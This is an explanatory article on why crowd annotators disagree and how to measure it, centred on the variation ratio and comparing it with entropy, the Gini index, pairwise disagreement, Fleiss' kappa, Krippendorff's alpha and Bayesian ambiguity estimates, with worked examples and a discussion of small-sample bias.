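# Annotator disagreement and the variation ratio as a measure of task difficulty in crowd labelling

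## What is crowd labelling, and why do workers give different answers?

Crowd labelling means dividing a large labelling job into small tasks and paying many people, usually over the internet, to do them. A task may be to sort a photo into a category, or to mark a tweet as positive, neutral or negative. Developers of AI systems use the finished labels to train models and to check the models' answers. The people who do the tasks are most often called workers or annotators. The label that one worker gives to one task is called a vote.

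Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that opened in late 2005, was the best-known place for this work for about twenty years. Employers, called requesters, posted small jobs, and approved workers picked them up. Kauffman (2026), who relied on the site for a full-time income, lists jobs ranging from surveys to content moderation and AI training in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, and puts the number of people who once signed up at more than 500,000. Amazon closed the marketplace on September 30, 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2026), but researchers still widely use datasets labelled there to study disagreement.

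GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report for the German development ministry, distinguishes online platforms such as Appen and Clickworker, which treat workers as independent contractors, from outsourcing firms such as Sama and CloudFactory, which mostly employ them in offices on short contracts. Much of this workforce lives in India, the Philippines, Kenya and other low-wage countries. A better-paid tier has also emerged, which includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent holders of advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays its contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Large language models are also increasingly used as annotators, as Singer, Arab and colleagues note in *On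 the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026).

### Why each task goes to several workers

A requester who posts a task usually does not know the right answer and often knows little about the worker who will supply it, so a single answer is hard to check. One safeguard is to test workers on tasks whose answers the requester already knows, either in an entrance test or by hiding those tasks among the ordinary ones. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing*, point out that many workers refuse to take an unpaid test and that every hidden test question costs money without producing a new label. The usual safeguard is redundancy, which means sending each task to several workers and comparing their answers.

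Suppose ten workers look at the same small photo and answer "Which animal is this?" by choosing dog, deer or horse. Six choose dog, three choose deer and one chooses horse, but the requester needs one label for the photo.

The simplest way to get a single label is majority vote, which takes the most popular answer, here "dog". It needs a separate rule for ties, which are common when an even number of workers choose between two options. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) had ten people judge whether each video was authentic or manipulated, and counted a 5–5 tie as "authentic" to limit false alarms.

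Majority vote treats all workers as equally reliable, which they are not. Truth inference estimates the correct answer from several votes, usually by giving more weight to workers who seem more reliable. If the three people who chose "deer" have agreed with the consensus on nearly every other photo, while several of the six who chose "dog" have a poor record, truth inference may return "deer", against the majority.

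The recorded truth, which researchers also call the gold label or ground truth, is different from both of these results. It is the answer that a dataset's makers have recorded as correct, often after experts have examined the task. Most tasks in everyday labelling have no recorded truth, because the purpose of asking the crowd is to find the answer. Where one exists, researchers can use it to check whether the majority was right, although it is also a human judgement and can be mistaken.

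Once the requester has recorded the label "dog", it looks exactly like one on which all ten workers agreed. The variation ratio preserves some information about the split by measuring the share of votes that did not go to the most popular answer, which is four in ten here. That figure may mean the photo was hard, depending on why four workers did not choose "dog".

### Four reasons why votes split

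Workers may disagree because the task is hard, even though it has a right answer. CIFAR-10H, a collection of votes on tiny photos from the web, contains a case much like the running example. About fifty workers voted on each photo, and *Scaling and Disagreements* (Uma, Almanea and Poesio, 2022) reproduces one that drew 33 votes for dog, 13 for deer and 4 for horse. The recorded answer is deer, which most of the workers missed. The image is so poor that a careful person can easily get it wrong, but nobody would argue that the animal is both a deer and a dog.

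An ambiguous task is different because its wording or content supports more than one answer. Uma and colleagues give an example from a conversation about moving freight by rail. The speakers discuss coupling an engine to a boxcar at Elmira, then one of them mentions "it", and a worker has to say what "it" refers to. At that point, it could be either the engine or the boxcar. Only a later remark about oranges suggests the boxcar, since an engine cannot be filled with oranges. More skill or care would not help a worker who sees only the earlier part of the conversation, because that part doesn't contain the information needed to choose.

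Ambiguity can also come from the available answers. In LabelMe, another image collection, workers sort outdoor scenes into eight categories. For one street scene, the recorded correct answer is "inside city"; one worker chose that and two chose "tall building". Both descriptions fit the picture, but workers could choose only one and had no particular reason to agree on which.

A third possible reason is that a worker answered a clear task incorrectly. Zheng and colleagues give the example of asking whether "iPad Two 16GB WiFi White" and "iPad 2nd generation 16GB WiFi White" in a shop's catalogue are the same product. They are, as anyone who knows the products and reads both names will see, so a "no" is a worker error. It may come from a spammer, who answers at random to collect the payment, or just as easily from someone who does not know that "Two" and "2nd generation" mean the same model.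 More rarely, it may come from someone who gives wrong answers on purpose.

Conscientious workers will also make careless mistakes if their employer makes them work too fast. In the GIZ report, annotators and content moderators say they have only seconds for each item, in queues that often run to hundreds or thousands of items per shift.

Finally, workers may judge differently without any of them being wrong. Uma and colleagues describe ArMIS, a set of Arabic tweets that three annotators marked as misogynistic or not. The researchers chose the three for their political views (one liberal, one moderate, one conservative) and told them to judge from their own perspective. If the liberal annotator marks a tweet as misogynistic and the conservative one does not, neither has misread it. Researchers call such differences between defensible labels human label variation. Uma and colleagues therefore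 collected no gold labels for these tweets. When they needed a single answer to score their models, they used the majority vote, which they describe as a compromise.

These causes often occur together. In the 6–3–1 example, the photo may be blurred enough that attentive people hesitate between dog and deer, while the lone vote for horse comes from someone who clicked without looking. The same counts could also come from ten careful workers, or from a photo that shows a dog and a deer side by side. One way to identify the cause is to ask the annotators. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in their context, annotators reviewed the cases where they had chosen different labels and recorded the reason. They could mark a difference as an error, as subjective (the other person's reading was valid, though they did not share it) or as "orthogonal" (both labels were correct at once).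 Some disagreements received more than one mark.

### Why the cause matters

How a requester should respond to a split vote depends on its cause. If a worker is careless or unskilled, the requester can replace that person or give their votes less weight. If the task is ambiguous, the requester can rewrite the question, supply the missing context, or let workers choose more than one answer. If the task is hard, more votes can help, provided that competent workers lean towards the right answer. In the blurred deer example, they leaned towards "dog", and adding fifty similar workers to the original fifty would probably have confirmed that answer. A sharper image or a wildlife expert would have helped more. If workers legitimately differ, there may be nothing to fix, and it makes sense to keep the disagreement and record how many people held each view.

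Misjudging why workers disagree can damage the dataset. A requester may assume that outvoted workers are bad workers and drop them. In the deer example, this removes the people who saw the animal correctly. In the tweet example, it removes whichever political view was in the minority, and a model trained on the remaining labels will learn the majority's view as though it were a fact. A requester who instead treats every split as a valuable difference of opinion will keep the random clicks of spammers. Researchers still dispute how much of the disagreement in a typical dataset is noise and how much is information, but few would now treat all of it the same way.

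### Data, task and annotator factors

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on language data, groups the causes of disagreement slightly differently, by where they arise.

Data factors come from the item itself and include poor quality, missing context and ambiguous language. The blurred deer and the unclear "it" are examples. Task factors come from what the requester asks and how, and include vague guidelines, a confusing interface, a rating scale with too many steps and the order in which items appear. The overlap between "inside city" and "tall building" is a task factor. Annotator factors come from the worker and range from moral values, political attitudes and lived experience to inconsistency, poor work and answers chosen to maximise pay.

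The last group makes it hard to decide what to do about a split, because it includes both careless workers and workers with a different but reasonable view. Xu and Jurgens partly separate the two by also distinguishing systematic from random variation. A person with a settled view of what counts as offensive will tend to vote the same way on similar tweets, and a model can learn that pattern, whereas random clicking leaves no pattern to learn. The distinction does not perfectly match the one between right and wrong, however, because a spammer who always picks the first option is also systematic.

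*From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) traces the three-way division to a 2015 article by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, who named the content, the guidelines and the annotators as the sources of disagreement. Researchers classify some causes differently. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) treats poor work by annotators as a problem of annotation design, alongside unclear guidelines, and puts differences of perspective in a separate category. This grouping is closer to what a requester needs because it separates faults from opinions. It also assumes that the organiser could have prevented bad votes, which is sometimes true.

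Xu and Jurgens concede that the factors sometimes cannot be separated cleanly. The same text can be clear under one question and ambiguous under another. If the workers had been asked "Does this picture show a tall building?" about the same street scene, the conflict between the two categories would not have arisen. Readers with different backgrounds may also interpret the same unclear phrase in different ways. It can therefore be misleading to call a task difficult or ambiguous without saying what the workers had to do and who they were.

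### Votes on AI answers

Votes now shape AI models in a more direct way than labelling animals in photos. In a preference comparison, a worker reads two answers an AI model has given to the same request and says which is better. Developers use many such votes to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers by how well people are likely to rate them. They then train the first model to produce answers that score highly. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature on the people who train AI, ChatGPT owes its fluency partly to similar work by thousands of workers, hired by firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI, who wrote sample replies for the chatbot and rated its best answers.

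All four causes of a split vote can occur in these comparisons. One answer may contain a factual error that is hard to spot, the request may be unclear, a tired worker may skim both texts, or two attentive workers may want different things from a chatbot. Such differences in preference are harder to rule out here than with photos of animals. A developer can run code to see whether it works, but according to the same feature, no objective test shows whether an advertising text is good. Many preference comparisons have no recorded truth, and it is not obvious that they could have one.

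## How is the variation ratio calculated, and what does it leave out?

As a formula, the variation ratio is

v = 1 − f_m/N

where N is the number of votes and f_m is the number that the most popular answer received. Statisticians call the most popular answer the mode, hence the m. For the photo with the 6–3–1 vote, v = 1 − 6/10 = 0.4. A unanimous task has v = 0. If two answers tie for first place, it makes no difference which of them counts as the mode, so v needs no tie rule.

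The variation ratio, v, goes back to Linton Freeman's textbook *Elementary applied statistics* (1965). According to Wilcox's *Indices of Qualitative Variation* (1967), Freeman offered it as a check on how well the mode, the most common answer, summarises all the answers. A higher v means a less adequate summary. Wilcox wrote for colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory who were analysing opinion surveys on defence policy. Answers to such surveys often have no natural order, so the standard deviation can't be used, and Wilcox complained that textbooks often offered no alternative. In a survey of this kind, a high v simply means that people hold different opinions, and the formula has no term for difficulty.

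v is also the error rate of the majority label as a prediction of individual votes. Guessing "dog" for a vote drawn at random from the photo's ten would be wrong four times in ten. This rate can be far from the workers' own error rate. The blurred deer photo from CIFAR-10H has v = 17/50 = 0.34, yet 37 of its 50 workers, or 74%, were wrong. Even v = 0 does not guarantee a correct label. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey of agreement measures, point out that two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be mistaken.

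### The highest possible value

The variation ratio can never reach 1, because the most popular answer always has at least one vote. Its maximum depends on the number of options, k, and the number of votes.

Suppose N workers choose among k options. If every option had fewer than N/k votes, the votes would add up to less than N, which is impossible. The most popular option must therefore have at least N/k votes, and since votes come whole, at least N/k rounded up. Mathematicians write this rounded-up number as ceil(N/k). It follows that

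maximum v = 1 − ceil(N/k)/N

and this never exceeds 1 − 1/k. With ten votes on three animals, the most popular animal has at least four votes, so v cannot be higher than 0.6. The general limit for three options is 0.67, but ten workers cannot reach it because they cannot divide into three equal groups.

| Options (k) | Maximum v, 3 votes | Maximum v, 5 votes | Maximum v, 10 votes | Limit, 1 − 1/k |
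|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The same value can therefore mean different things depending on the number of options. On a yes-or-no question, v = 0.5 is the maximum and means the workers split evenly. With ten options, v = 0.5 is moderate, because half the workers agreed on one answer, whereas a large crowd clicking at random would produce a v close to 0.9. The value also depends on the number of votes. Three workers choosing between two options can split no more evenly than 2–1, which gives v = 0.33, and small groups tend to understate how divided a larger crowd would be.

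Dividing v by its limit puts tasks with different numbers of options on the same scale from 0 to 1:

normalised v = v · k/(k − 1)

Wilcox derived this form and named it MODVR. With three options, the photo's v of 0.4 becomes 0.6. The same v would become 0.8 for a 6–4 vote on a yes-or-no question, and 0.44 with ten options. Wilcox notes in a footnote that the index reaches 1 only when the votes divide evenly among the options, so ten votes on three animals can score at most 0.9. Dividing by the exact maximum for N votes would fix this but create a worse problem, because a 2–1 vote on a yes-or-no question would then score 1, the same as a 5–5 vote.

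A requester needs the normalised form to compare tasks with different numbers of options, for example when pooling several datasets. If every task in a dataset has the same number of options, normalising multiplies every v by the same constant, so the ranking of tasks does not change.

Normalised v also depends on what counts as an option. If the form lists ten animals but nobody could take the photo for anything except a dog or a deer, a 5–5 vote has a normalised v of 0.56. If the form lists only those two, the same vote scores 1. Artstein and Poesio describe the same weakness in S, an old agreement coefficient that also assumes all options are equally likely. A researcher can raise S just by adding categories that no one will ever use.

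### Entropy, pairs and margins

A more basic limitation is that v depends only on the size of the largest group. Suppose ten workers vote 6–4–0 on one photo and 6–2–2 on another. v is 0.4 for both, although the four workers who rejected "dog" agreed with each other on the first photo and split evenly on the second. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, use the same formula under the name "dissensus" and give this as its drawback. They pair it with entropy, which depends on every answer's share.

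Writing p for an answer's share of the votes, and summing over all the answers, entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Entropy is measured in bits and is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which answer a randomly chosen worker gave. An answer that nobody chose adds nothing to the entropy. A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0, and an even split among k options has the maximum, log₂ k, or 1.58 bits for three options. The 6–4–0 vote has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and the 6–2–2 vote has 1.37.

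The Gini index is

G = 1 − Σ p²

G is the probability that two votes drawn at random from the task will differ, if the first is put back before the second is drawn. A well-known measure of income inequality has a similar name but a different formula. Pairwise disagreement is the probability that the two votes will differ if the first is not put back. Wilcox calculates it with a method from a 1961 sociology textbook by John Mueller and Karl Schuessler, which multiplies the sizes of each pair of groups and adds up the products. For the 6–3–1 photo, this gives 6×3 + 6×1 + 3×1 = 27 pairs of workers who disagree. Ten workers form 45 pairs, so pairwise disagreement is 27/45 = 0.60. In general it equals G · N/(N − 1), and the difference between the two shrinks as the number of votes grows.

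The margin is the share of the most popular answer minus the share of the runner-up. Unlike the variation ratio, it is low when the vote is close.

| Votes | v | Entropy (bits) | Gini index | Pairwise disagreement | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–3–1 | 0.4 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.3 |
| 6–4–0 | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.2 |
| 6–2–2 | 0.4 | 1.37 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.4 |
| 5–5–0 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.0 |

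Entropy, the Gini index and pairwise disagreement all rank 6–2–2 as more divided than 6–4–0. The margin ranks 6–4–0 as more divided, because one worker switching from dog to deer would make it a tie, while 6–2–2 would need two. Requesters can use the margin to judge how secure the majority label is, but entropy is more informative about how many different answers the photo attracted. The variation ratio v and entropy can also rank two tasks in opposite orders, since 5–5–0 has a higher v than 6–2–2 but a lower entropy.

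None of this matters when there are only two options, because the share of one answer fixes the share of the other. Every measure can then be calculated from v. For example, the Gini index is 2v(1 − v) and the margin is 1 − 2v. If every task has the same number of votes, all five measures rank the tasks identically. Preference comparisons that do not allow ties have only two options, so this applies to them.

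The measures still differ in scale, even after normalisation. One opinion survey that Wilcox used as test data had 1,282 responses to a foreign policy question, divided 67%, 23% and 10%. For these responses, the normalised variation ratio is 0.49, while entropy divided by its maximum is 0.76. A cut-off such as "review every task above 0.5" would therefore select different tasks depending on the measure.

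### Answers that have an order

Many labelling tasks ask for a rating, but the variation ratio ignores how far apart the ratings are. Suppose ten workers rate how offensive two comments are on a scale from 1 to 5. On the first comment, six choose 3 and four choose 4, so they nearly agree. On the second, six choose 1 and four choose 5, so they have opposite views. The variation ratio is 0.4 for both, because it depends only on the share of workers who chose the most common rating. Entropy, the Gini index, simple pairwise disagreement and the margin also give the same value for both comments, because they use the sizes of the groups but not the ratings each group chose.

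The usual remedy is to measure how far apart the ratings are. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean rating, is 0.24 for the comment with 3s and 4s and 3.84 for the comment with 1s and 5s.

*AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models judge the urgency of medical cases, applies this idea to ratings on a four-level scale from A to D. The distance between two ratings is squared, so an A against a D, three steps apart, counts nine times as much as an A against a B. Raters can also choose a boundary label such as "A or B", which counts as agreeing with both A and B. The benchmark marks a case as disputed based on both the number of disagreements and their size, so a few votes far apart can be enough.

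Variance tends to be lower for items rated near either end of a scale, where ratings have less room to spread. Equally uncertain workers therefore appear to agree more about an item that deserves a 1 than about one that deserves a 3. *Let's Agree to Disagree*, a 2017 paper on crowdsourcing by Checco, Roitero and colleagues, introduces Φ, a measure meant to correct this. It comes from fitting a flexible curve to the ratings and adjusting for where the average lies. Φ is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for ratings spread evenly over the scale and negative when opinions gather at opposite ends. It can therefore distinguish polarised workers from workers who seem to be guessing, which v cannot do.

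### Agreement across a whole dataset

The variation ratio describes one task, but researchers who publish a dataset commonly report a single figure for all of it, such as Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. These statistics correct for chance, so they measure something different from the average split across tasks.

The correction is needed because some agreement happens by chance. Two people who label at random will agree on half the items if there are two equally likely options and on a third if there are three. Chance agreement is higher when some categories are more common than others. Artstein and Poesio give the example of sorting remarks in a conversation, where 95% are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two people who chose labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the remarks, so actual agreement of 90% would be slightly worse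 than chance.

Kappa-type statistics compare observed agreement, A_o, with the agreement expected by chance, A_e:

(A_o − A_e)/(1 − A_e)

The numerator is the agreement workers reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached. For Fleiss' kappa, observed agreement is the share of vote pairs that match on each task (one minus pairwise disagreement), averaged over all tasks. A_e, the agreement expected by chance, is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all votes in the dataset.

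Suppose workers agree equally often in two collections of animal photos, with 80% of pairs matching in each. In the first, dog, deer and horse each received a third of all votes, so A_e is 0.33 and kappa is 0.70. In the second, 90% of the votes went to dog and 5% to each of the others, which raises A_e to 0.815 and lowers kappa to −0.08.

Krippendorff's alpha expresses the same idea through disagreement:

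α = 1 − D_o/D_e

For unordered labels, D_o is the average pairwise disagreement within tasks, and D_e is the pairwise disagreement expected if pairs were drawn from all the votes in the dataset, regardless of task. Alpha is 1 when every task is unanimous (and more than one label is in use), and 0 when two votes on the same task are no more alike than two votes from anywhere in the dataset. With a suitable measure of distance, alpha also works for ordered answers. It can handle tasks with different numbers of votes, which *RedactionBench* (2026) needed for its labels marking which parts of a document to black out. Most of any document needs no redaction, so a labeller could match the others most of the time by marking everything as safe.

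A dataset can have a low alpha even though its workers agree on nearly every item. Checco and colleagues imagine 100 items, each labelled positive or negative by two workers. The workers agree on "positive" for 99 items and disagree on one, so the observed disagreement, D_o, is 0.01. Only one of the 200 votes is negative. A random pair of votes has a 2/200 chance of including it, so the expected disagreement, D_e, is also 0.01, and alpha is 0.

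If one of the 99 unanimous positives becomes a unanimous negative, alpha jumps to 0.66. The variation ratios are the same in both versions, with 99 tasks at v = 0 and one at v = 0.5. Alpha therefore cannot be calculated from the per-task values alone.

Small samples can produce the same effect. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) contains a toy example with six items and three votes on each. In one version, the votes are unanimous on five items and split 2–1 on the other, which gives an alpha of 0.7. Changing one vote so that a second item is split lowers alpha to 0.24, although the average variation ratio rises only from 0.06 to 0.11. A further change keeps the average at 0.11 but lowers alpha to −0.06. The votes are still unanimous on four of the six items, but all four have the same label.

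The pattern also appears in real datasets. In *Code as a Weapon* (2026), a collection of requests for malicious code, five AI models acting as judges sorted the requests into categories. In four of the eight source collections, they agreed on the same category for almost every request, yet Fleiss' kappa was close to zero or slightly negative. This combination of high agreement and low kappa is called the Feinstein–Cicchetti paradox. *PIVOTSBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models understand relationships between people, has a milder case, with an alpha of 0.64 on one dimension despite 86% exact agreement. Across all dimensions, exact agreement was slightly lower, at 84%, but alpha was higher, at 0.81.

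Checco and colleagues conclude that alpha mixes up agreement among workers with the reliability of data. One defence of alpha is that if no item received a unanimous "negative", the votes provide no evidence that workers can recognise a negative item, and someone who ticked "positive" without looking would have produced almost the same data. Klaus Krippendorff, after whom alpha is named, argued that data in which every vote is identical should count as completely unreliable. That is a sensible warning about whether a labelling scheme works, but it has little bearing on how divided the workers were on any particular task.

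A low alpha can also reflect real division. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), people judged whether chatbots' replies showed various humanlike behaviours. For behaviours suggesting agency, average agreement was 72% and alpha was 0.25. Uneven labels may have lowered alpha here too, but with only two options, 72% agreement still leaves plenty of disagreement. Readers need uncorrected figures next to the corrected one to tell whether a low alpha reflects uneven labels or real division. *CroissantMiner* (2026), for which 22 annotators checked descriptions of datasets in 102 papers, reports that 95% of cases had a majority and adds Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected statistic that is less sensitive to uneven labels. Counting the tasks at each value of v would show the splits more directly.

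### Votes cast by models

The variation ratio is also used in active learning, where a partly trained model helps choose which examples people should label next. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) introduced it to active learning for images in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*. They ran a model repeatedly on each picture, with random parts of the network switched off, and requested labels for the pictures whose leading answer had the lowest average probability. On handwritten digits, their model reached a 5% error rate with 295 labelled images chosen this way, compared with 355 chosen by entropy and 835 chosen at random.

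*Active Learning using Deep Bayesian Networks for Surgical Workflow Analysis* (2018) uses the vote-counting form, 1 − f_m/T, where T is the number of repeated predictions. Mickus and colleagues count one vote from each of several models. The arithmetic is the same as for human votes, but the result describes the models' uncertainty. For example, a picture that every worker labels "deer" can have a high variation ratio among models trained on too few pictures of deer.

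## How many votes are needed to measure disagreement on one task?

The ten workers who voted 6–3–1 on the animal photo are a small sample of the people who might have done the job. Another ten could easily have voted 7–2–1 or 5–4–1, which would give a different variation ratio. A requester usually wants the true variation ratio, the value they would get if everyone in the pool of available workers voted on the photo. On average, small samples underestimate this value, making workers look more united than they are.

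### Why small samples understate disagreement

Suppose half of all workers would call a blurred animal a dog and the other half a deer, so the true v is 0.5. If three of them vote, they have a 1 in 4 chance of all agreeing, which gives v = 0, and a 3 in 4 chance of splitting 2–1, which gives v = 0.33. The average is 0.25, half the true value.

This happens because v depends on whichever answer happens to win. Suppose "dog" is the most popular answer overall. Its share of the votes in a sample is correct on average, however small the sample. The winning share equals the share for "dog" when "dog" wins and is higher when "deer" wins, so on average it exceeds the true share for "dog". Since v is one minus the winning share, it is too low on average.

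The table shows the average v for three different pools of workers choosing between two options.

| True split | True v | Average v, 3 votes | 5 votes | 10 votes | 100 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| 70–30 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 90–10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The bias is largest when the pool is evenly divided and almost disappears when one answer dominates, because the same answer then wins nearly every sample. Small samples therefore hide differences between tasks. The true v differs by 0.20 between the first two pools, but the average sample v differs by only 0.04 with three votes. More options increase the bias. If workers divide evenly among three animals, the true v is 0.67, but the sample v averages 0.37 with three votes and 0.44 with five.

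Averaging over thousands of tasks cancels random error but not the bias. A dataset with ten votes per task will tend to look more contentious than one with three, even if the tasks and workers are alike. No formula can correct this for every split, because the average of anything calculated from N votes changes smoothly as the true shares change, whereas the true v has a sharp peak where two options tie.

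### A scale with very few steps

A single vote always gives v = 0, because the only answer is also the most popular one. With five votes on two options, v can only be 0, 0.2 or 0.4, and with ten votes it can take six values.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) collected five votes on each of 225 natural language inference tasks. In these tasks, a worker reads a short text and decides whether a statement about it is definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The variation ratio v was 0 for 105 tasks, 0.2 for 68, 0.4 for 48 and 0.6 for 4. A requester who wanted to review the 22 most divided tasks would have to take the four at 0.6 and pick 18 of the 48 at 0.4 arbitrarily.

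Chance also affects which of these steps a task falls on. If 70% of the pool favours one of two answers, five workers will still all agree about 17% of the time. Even when the pool is split equally, all five will agree about 6% of the time.

Riedler and colleagues tested how much their results depended on any one vote. They removed one annotator's vote from each task, recalculated the entropy, repeated this for each of the five annotators and averaged the results. Mean entropy fell from 0.468 to 0.430 bits, and from 0.538 to 0.495 in a second version of the tasks that replaced the text with a photograph. Measured disagreement fell by about 8% in both versions, although the remaining votes were the same. The difference the researchers cared about, between text and photographs, hardly changed (0.070 with five votes and 0.065 with four). Comparisons between groups of tasks are therefore much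 safer if every task has the same number of votes.

The variation ratio behaves differently in this test. The vote counts for the text version imply that the mean v is 0.156 with five votes, 0.155 with four and 0.137 with three. With two options, going from an even number of votes to the next odd number does not change the average v, so a fifth vote does not reduce the bias that remains after four, although it does prevent ties.

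### Pairwise disagreement has no such bias

Pairwise disagreement, the share of pairs of votes that differ, is correct on average with two or more votes. Two workers drawn at random from an evenly divided pool have a 50% chance of disagreeing, regardless of how many other people vote, so pairwise disagreement averages 0.5 whether there are two votes or a hundred. For the text tasks above, mean pairwise disagreement is 0.267 with five votes, and leaving out one vote at a time does not change it.

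The Gini index, the chance that two votes drawn with replacement differ, is biased. *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations* (Klugmann and Kondermann, 2025) shows that with N votes, the index on average equals the true value multiplied by (N − 1)/N, so it averages 20% too low with five votes. Converting the index to pairwise disagreement removes the bias.

Pairwise disagreement is right on average but can be very imprecise for a single task. With two votes, it is either 0 or 1, and neither is close to the true value for an evenly divided pool. These errors cancel out over many tasks, so pairwise disagreement is better than v for describing a whole dataset with few votes per task.

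### A confidence interval for the top share

A requester can show how uncertain v is for a single task by calculating a confidence interval for the winning answer's share of the votes and subtracting both ends from one. Wilson's method is standard for shares and works better with few votes than the simple "plus or minus" formula in most textbooks. For the photo with six votes out of ten for "dog", the 95% interval for the share runs from 31% to 83%, so the interval for v runs from 0.17 to 0.69. The upper end is above 0.67, the maximum v for three options.

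That impossible value shows a weakness of the method. The interval estimates the share of workers who would choose "dog", but "dog" might not be the most popular answer in the pool. If its true share were 31%, another animal would have to be ahead. The interval is more trustworthy when the top answer has a clear lead.

With 60 votes out of 100, the interval for v narrows to between 0.31 and 0.50. As a rule of thumb, a requester needs about 100 votes to estimate an answer's share to within ten percentage points, and nearly 400 to estimate it to within five. Five unanimous votes are compatible with a true v as high as 0.43.

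Bootstrapping is another way to estimate uncertainty. It draws new samples from the votes already collected, putting each vote back after drawing it, and measures how much the result varies. This works badly with very few votes, as Homan, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2022) show in *Annotator Response Distributions as a Sampling Frame*. In their data, five people had judged whether each of 6,393 images fitted its label. For 2,487 images, all five said yes. Resampling raised the expected number to 2,692, because a unanimous vote can only produce more unanimous votes, while a 4–1 vote sometimes becomes 5–0. Smoothing the data, which in effect adds imaginary votes for every answer, lowered the number to 1,868. These two estimates of unanimous agreement differ by more than 800 images, and five votes per image are too few to settle which is closer.

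### A Bayesian estimate of ambiguity

Klugmann and Kondermann, who work for the data company Quality Match, attach the uncertainty directly to a measure of disagreement. They start with the problem that v can make a vote look almost settled when most of the workers could not answer. Many forms include a "can't solve" button, and if eight workers press it while two choose "dog", v is only 0.2.

Their measure treats "can't solve" differently from the other answers. It is the probability that a worker finds the task unsolvable or, failing that, disagrees with a second worker who also found it solvable:

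ambiguity = 1 − Σ q_k² / (1 − q_cs)

Here q_cs is the share of workers who choose "can't solve", and q_k is the share who choose answer k from the other answers. The ambiguity is defined as 1 if everyone chooses "can't solve", and the formula reduces to the Gini index if nobody does. The formula gives an ambiguity of 0.8 for the vote with eight "can't solve" and two "dog".

Because the true shares are unknown, the Bayesian method considers every possible set of shares and works out how plausible each one is, given the votes. This requires a starting assumption, called a prior. Klugmann and Kondermann normally assume that all possible sets of shares are equally plausible before anyone votes. Each vote then makes the sets with a high share for that answer more plausible. Let a_k be the number of votes for an answer plus one, a_cs the number of "can't solve" votes plus one, and A the total of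 all these numbers. The average ambiguity over all the plausible shares is

expected ambiguity = 1 − Σ a_k(a_k + 1) / [A(A − a_cs + 1)]

Suppose the form for the 6–3–1 photo had a "can't solve" button that nobody pressed. The values of a_k are 7, 4 and 2, a_cs is 1 and A is 14. The sum is 7×8 + 4×5 + 2×3 = 82, and the expected ambiguity is 1 − 82/(14×14) = 0.58, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If 100 workers had voted 60–30–10, the expected ambiguity would be 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The plain Gini index is 0.54 in both cases, so it doesn't show that the second result is more certain.

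When a task has few votes, the prior can affect the estimate more than the votes do. With three animals and a "can't solve" button, the expected ambiguity is 0.63 before anyone has voted, and five unanimous votes for "dog" lower it only to 0.43. Klugmann and Kondermann give a similar example with entropy. The entropy of a 10–1–1 vote, divided by its maximum, is 0.52, but the Bayesian estimate is about 0.64, which they call surprising for such a clear majority. They acknowledge that no prior is best in every case. A requester with many tasks can instead estimate the prior from the whole dataset. If clear agreement is common in that dataset, five matching votes then count as stronger evidence of it.

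### What 100 votes changed

The best-known test of whether five votes are enough is ChaosNLI, which Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) describe in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* They collected 100 new votes on each of 4,645 tasks from three existing datasets. Two of these, SNLI and MNLI, used the same three answers as the entailment tasks described earlier and already had five votes per task. They took only the 3,113 SNLI and MNLI tasks on which the winning answer had received exactly three of the five votes. The other 1,532 tasks came from αNLI, where workers choose the more likely of two explanations for a short story. Each of these tasks had a single original label.

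Collecting so many votes makes quality hard to control, because a requester who wants to measure disagreement cannot remove workers for disagreeing. Nie and colleagues therefore tested workers on separate tasks for which more than 95% of about 50 earlier voters had chosen the same answer. Workers had to get five of these right to start and then complete 10 to 12 more as training. About one in ten of the later tasks was a hidden check, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75%. About 40% of applicants for the SNLI and MNLI tasks failed the entrance test.

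The new votes produced a different majority answer for 25% of the SNLI tasks, 32% of the MNLI tasks and 11% of the αNLI tasks. The SNLI and MNLI figures are high partly because the researchers had selected tasks with close votes. The known changes affect about 4% of the full SNLI development set and 5% of the full MNLI set, but nobody relabelled the tasks with clearer majorities. Sampling error alone could explain changes on this scale. If every split between two answers is equally plausible beforehand, the winner of a 3–2 vote has a 34% chance of being the less popular answer in the wider pool of annotators.

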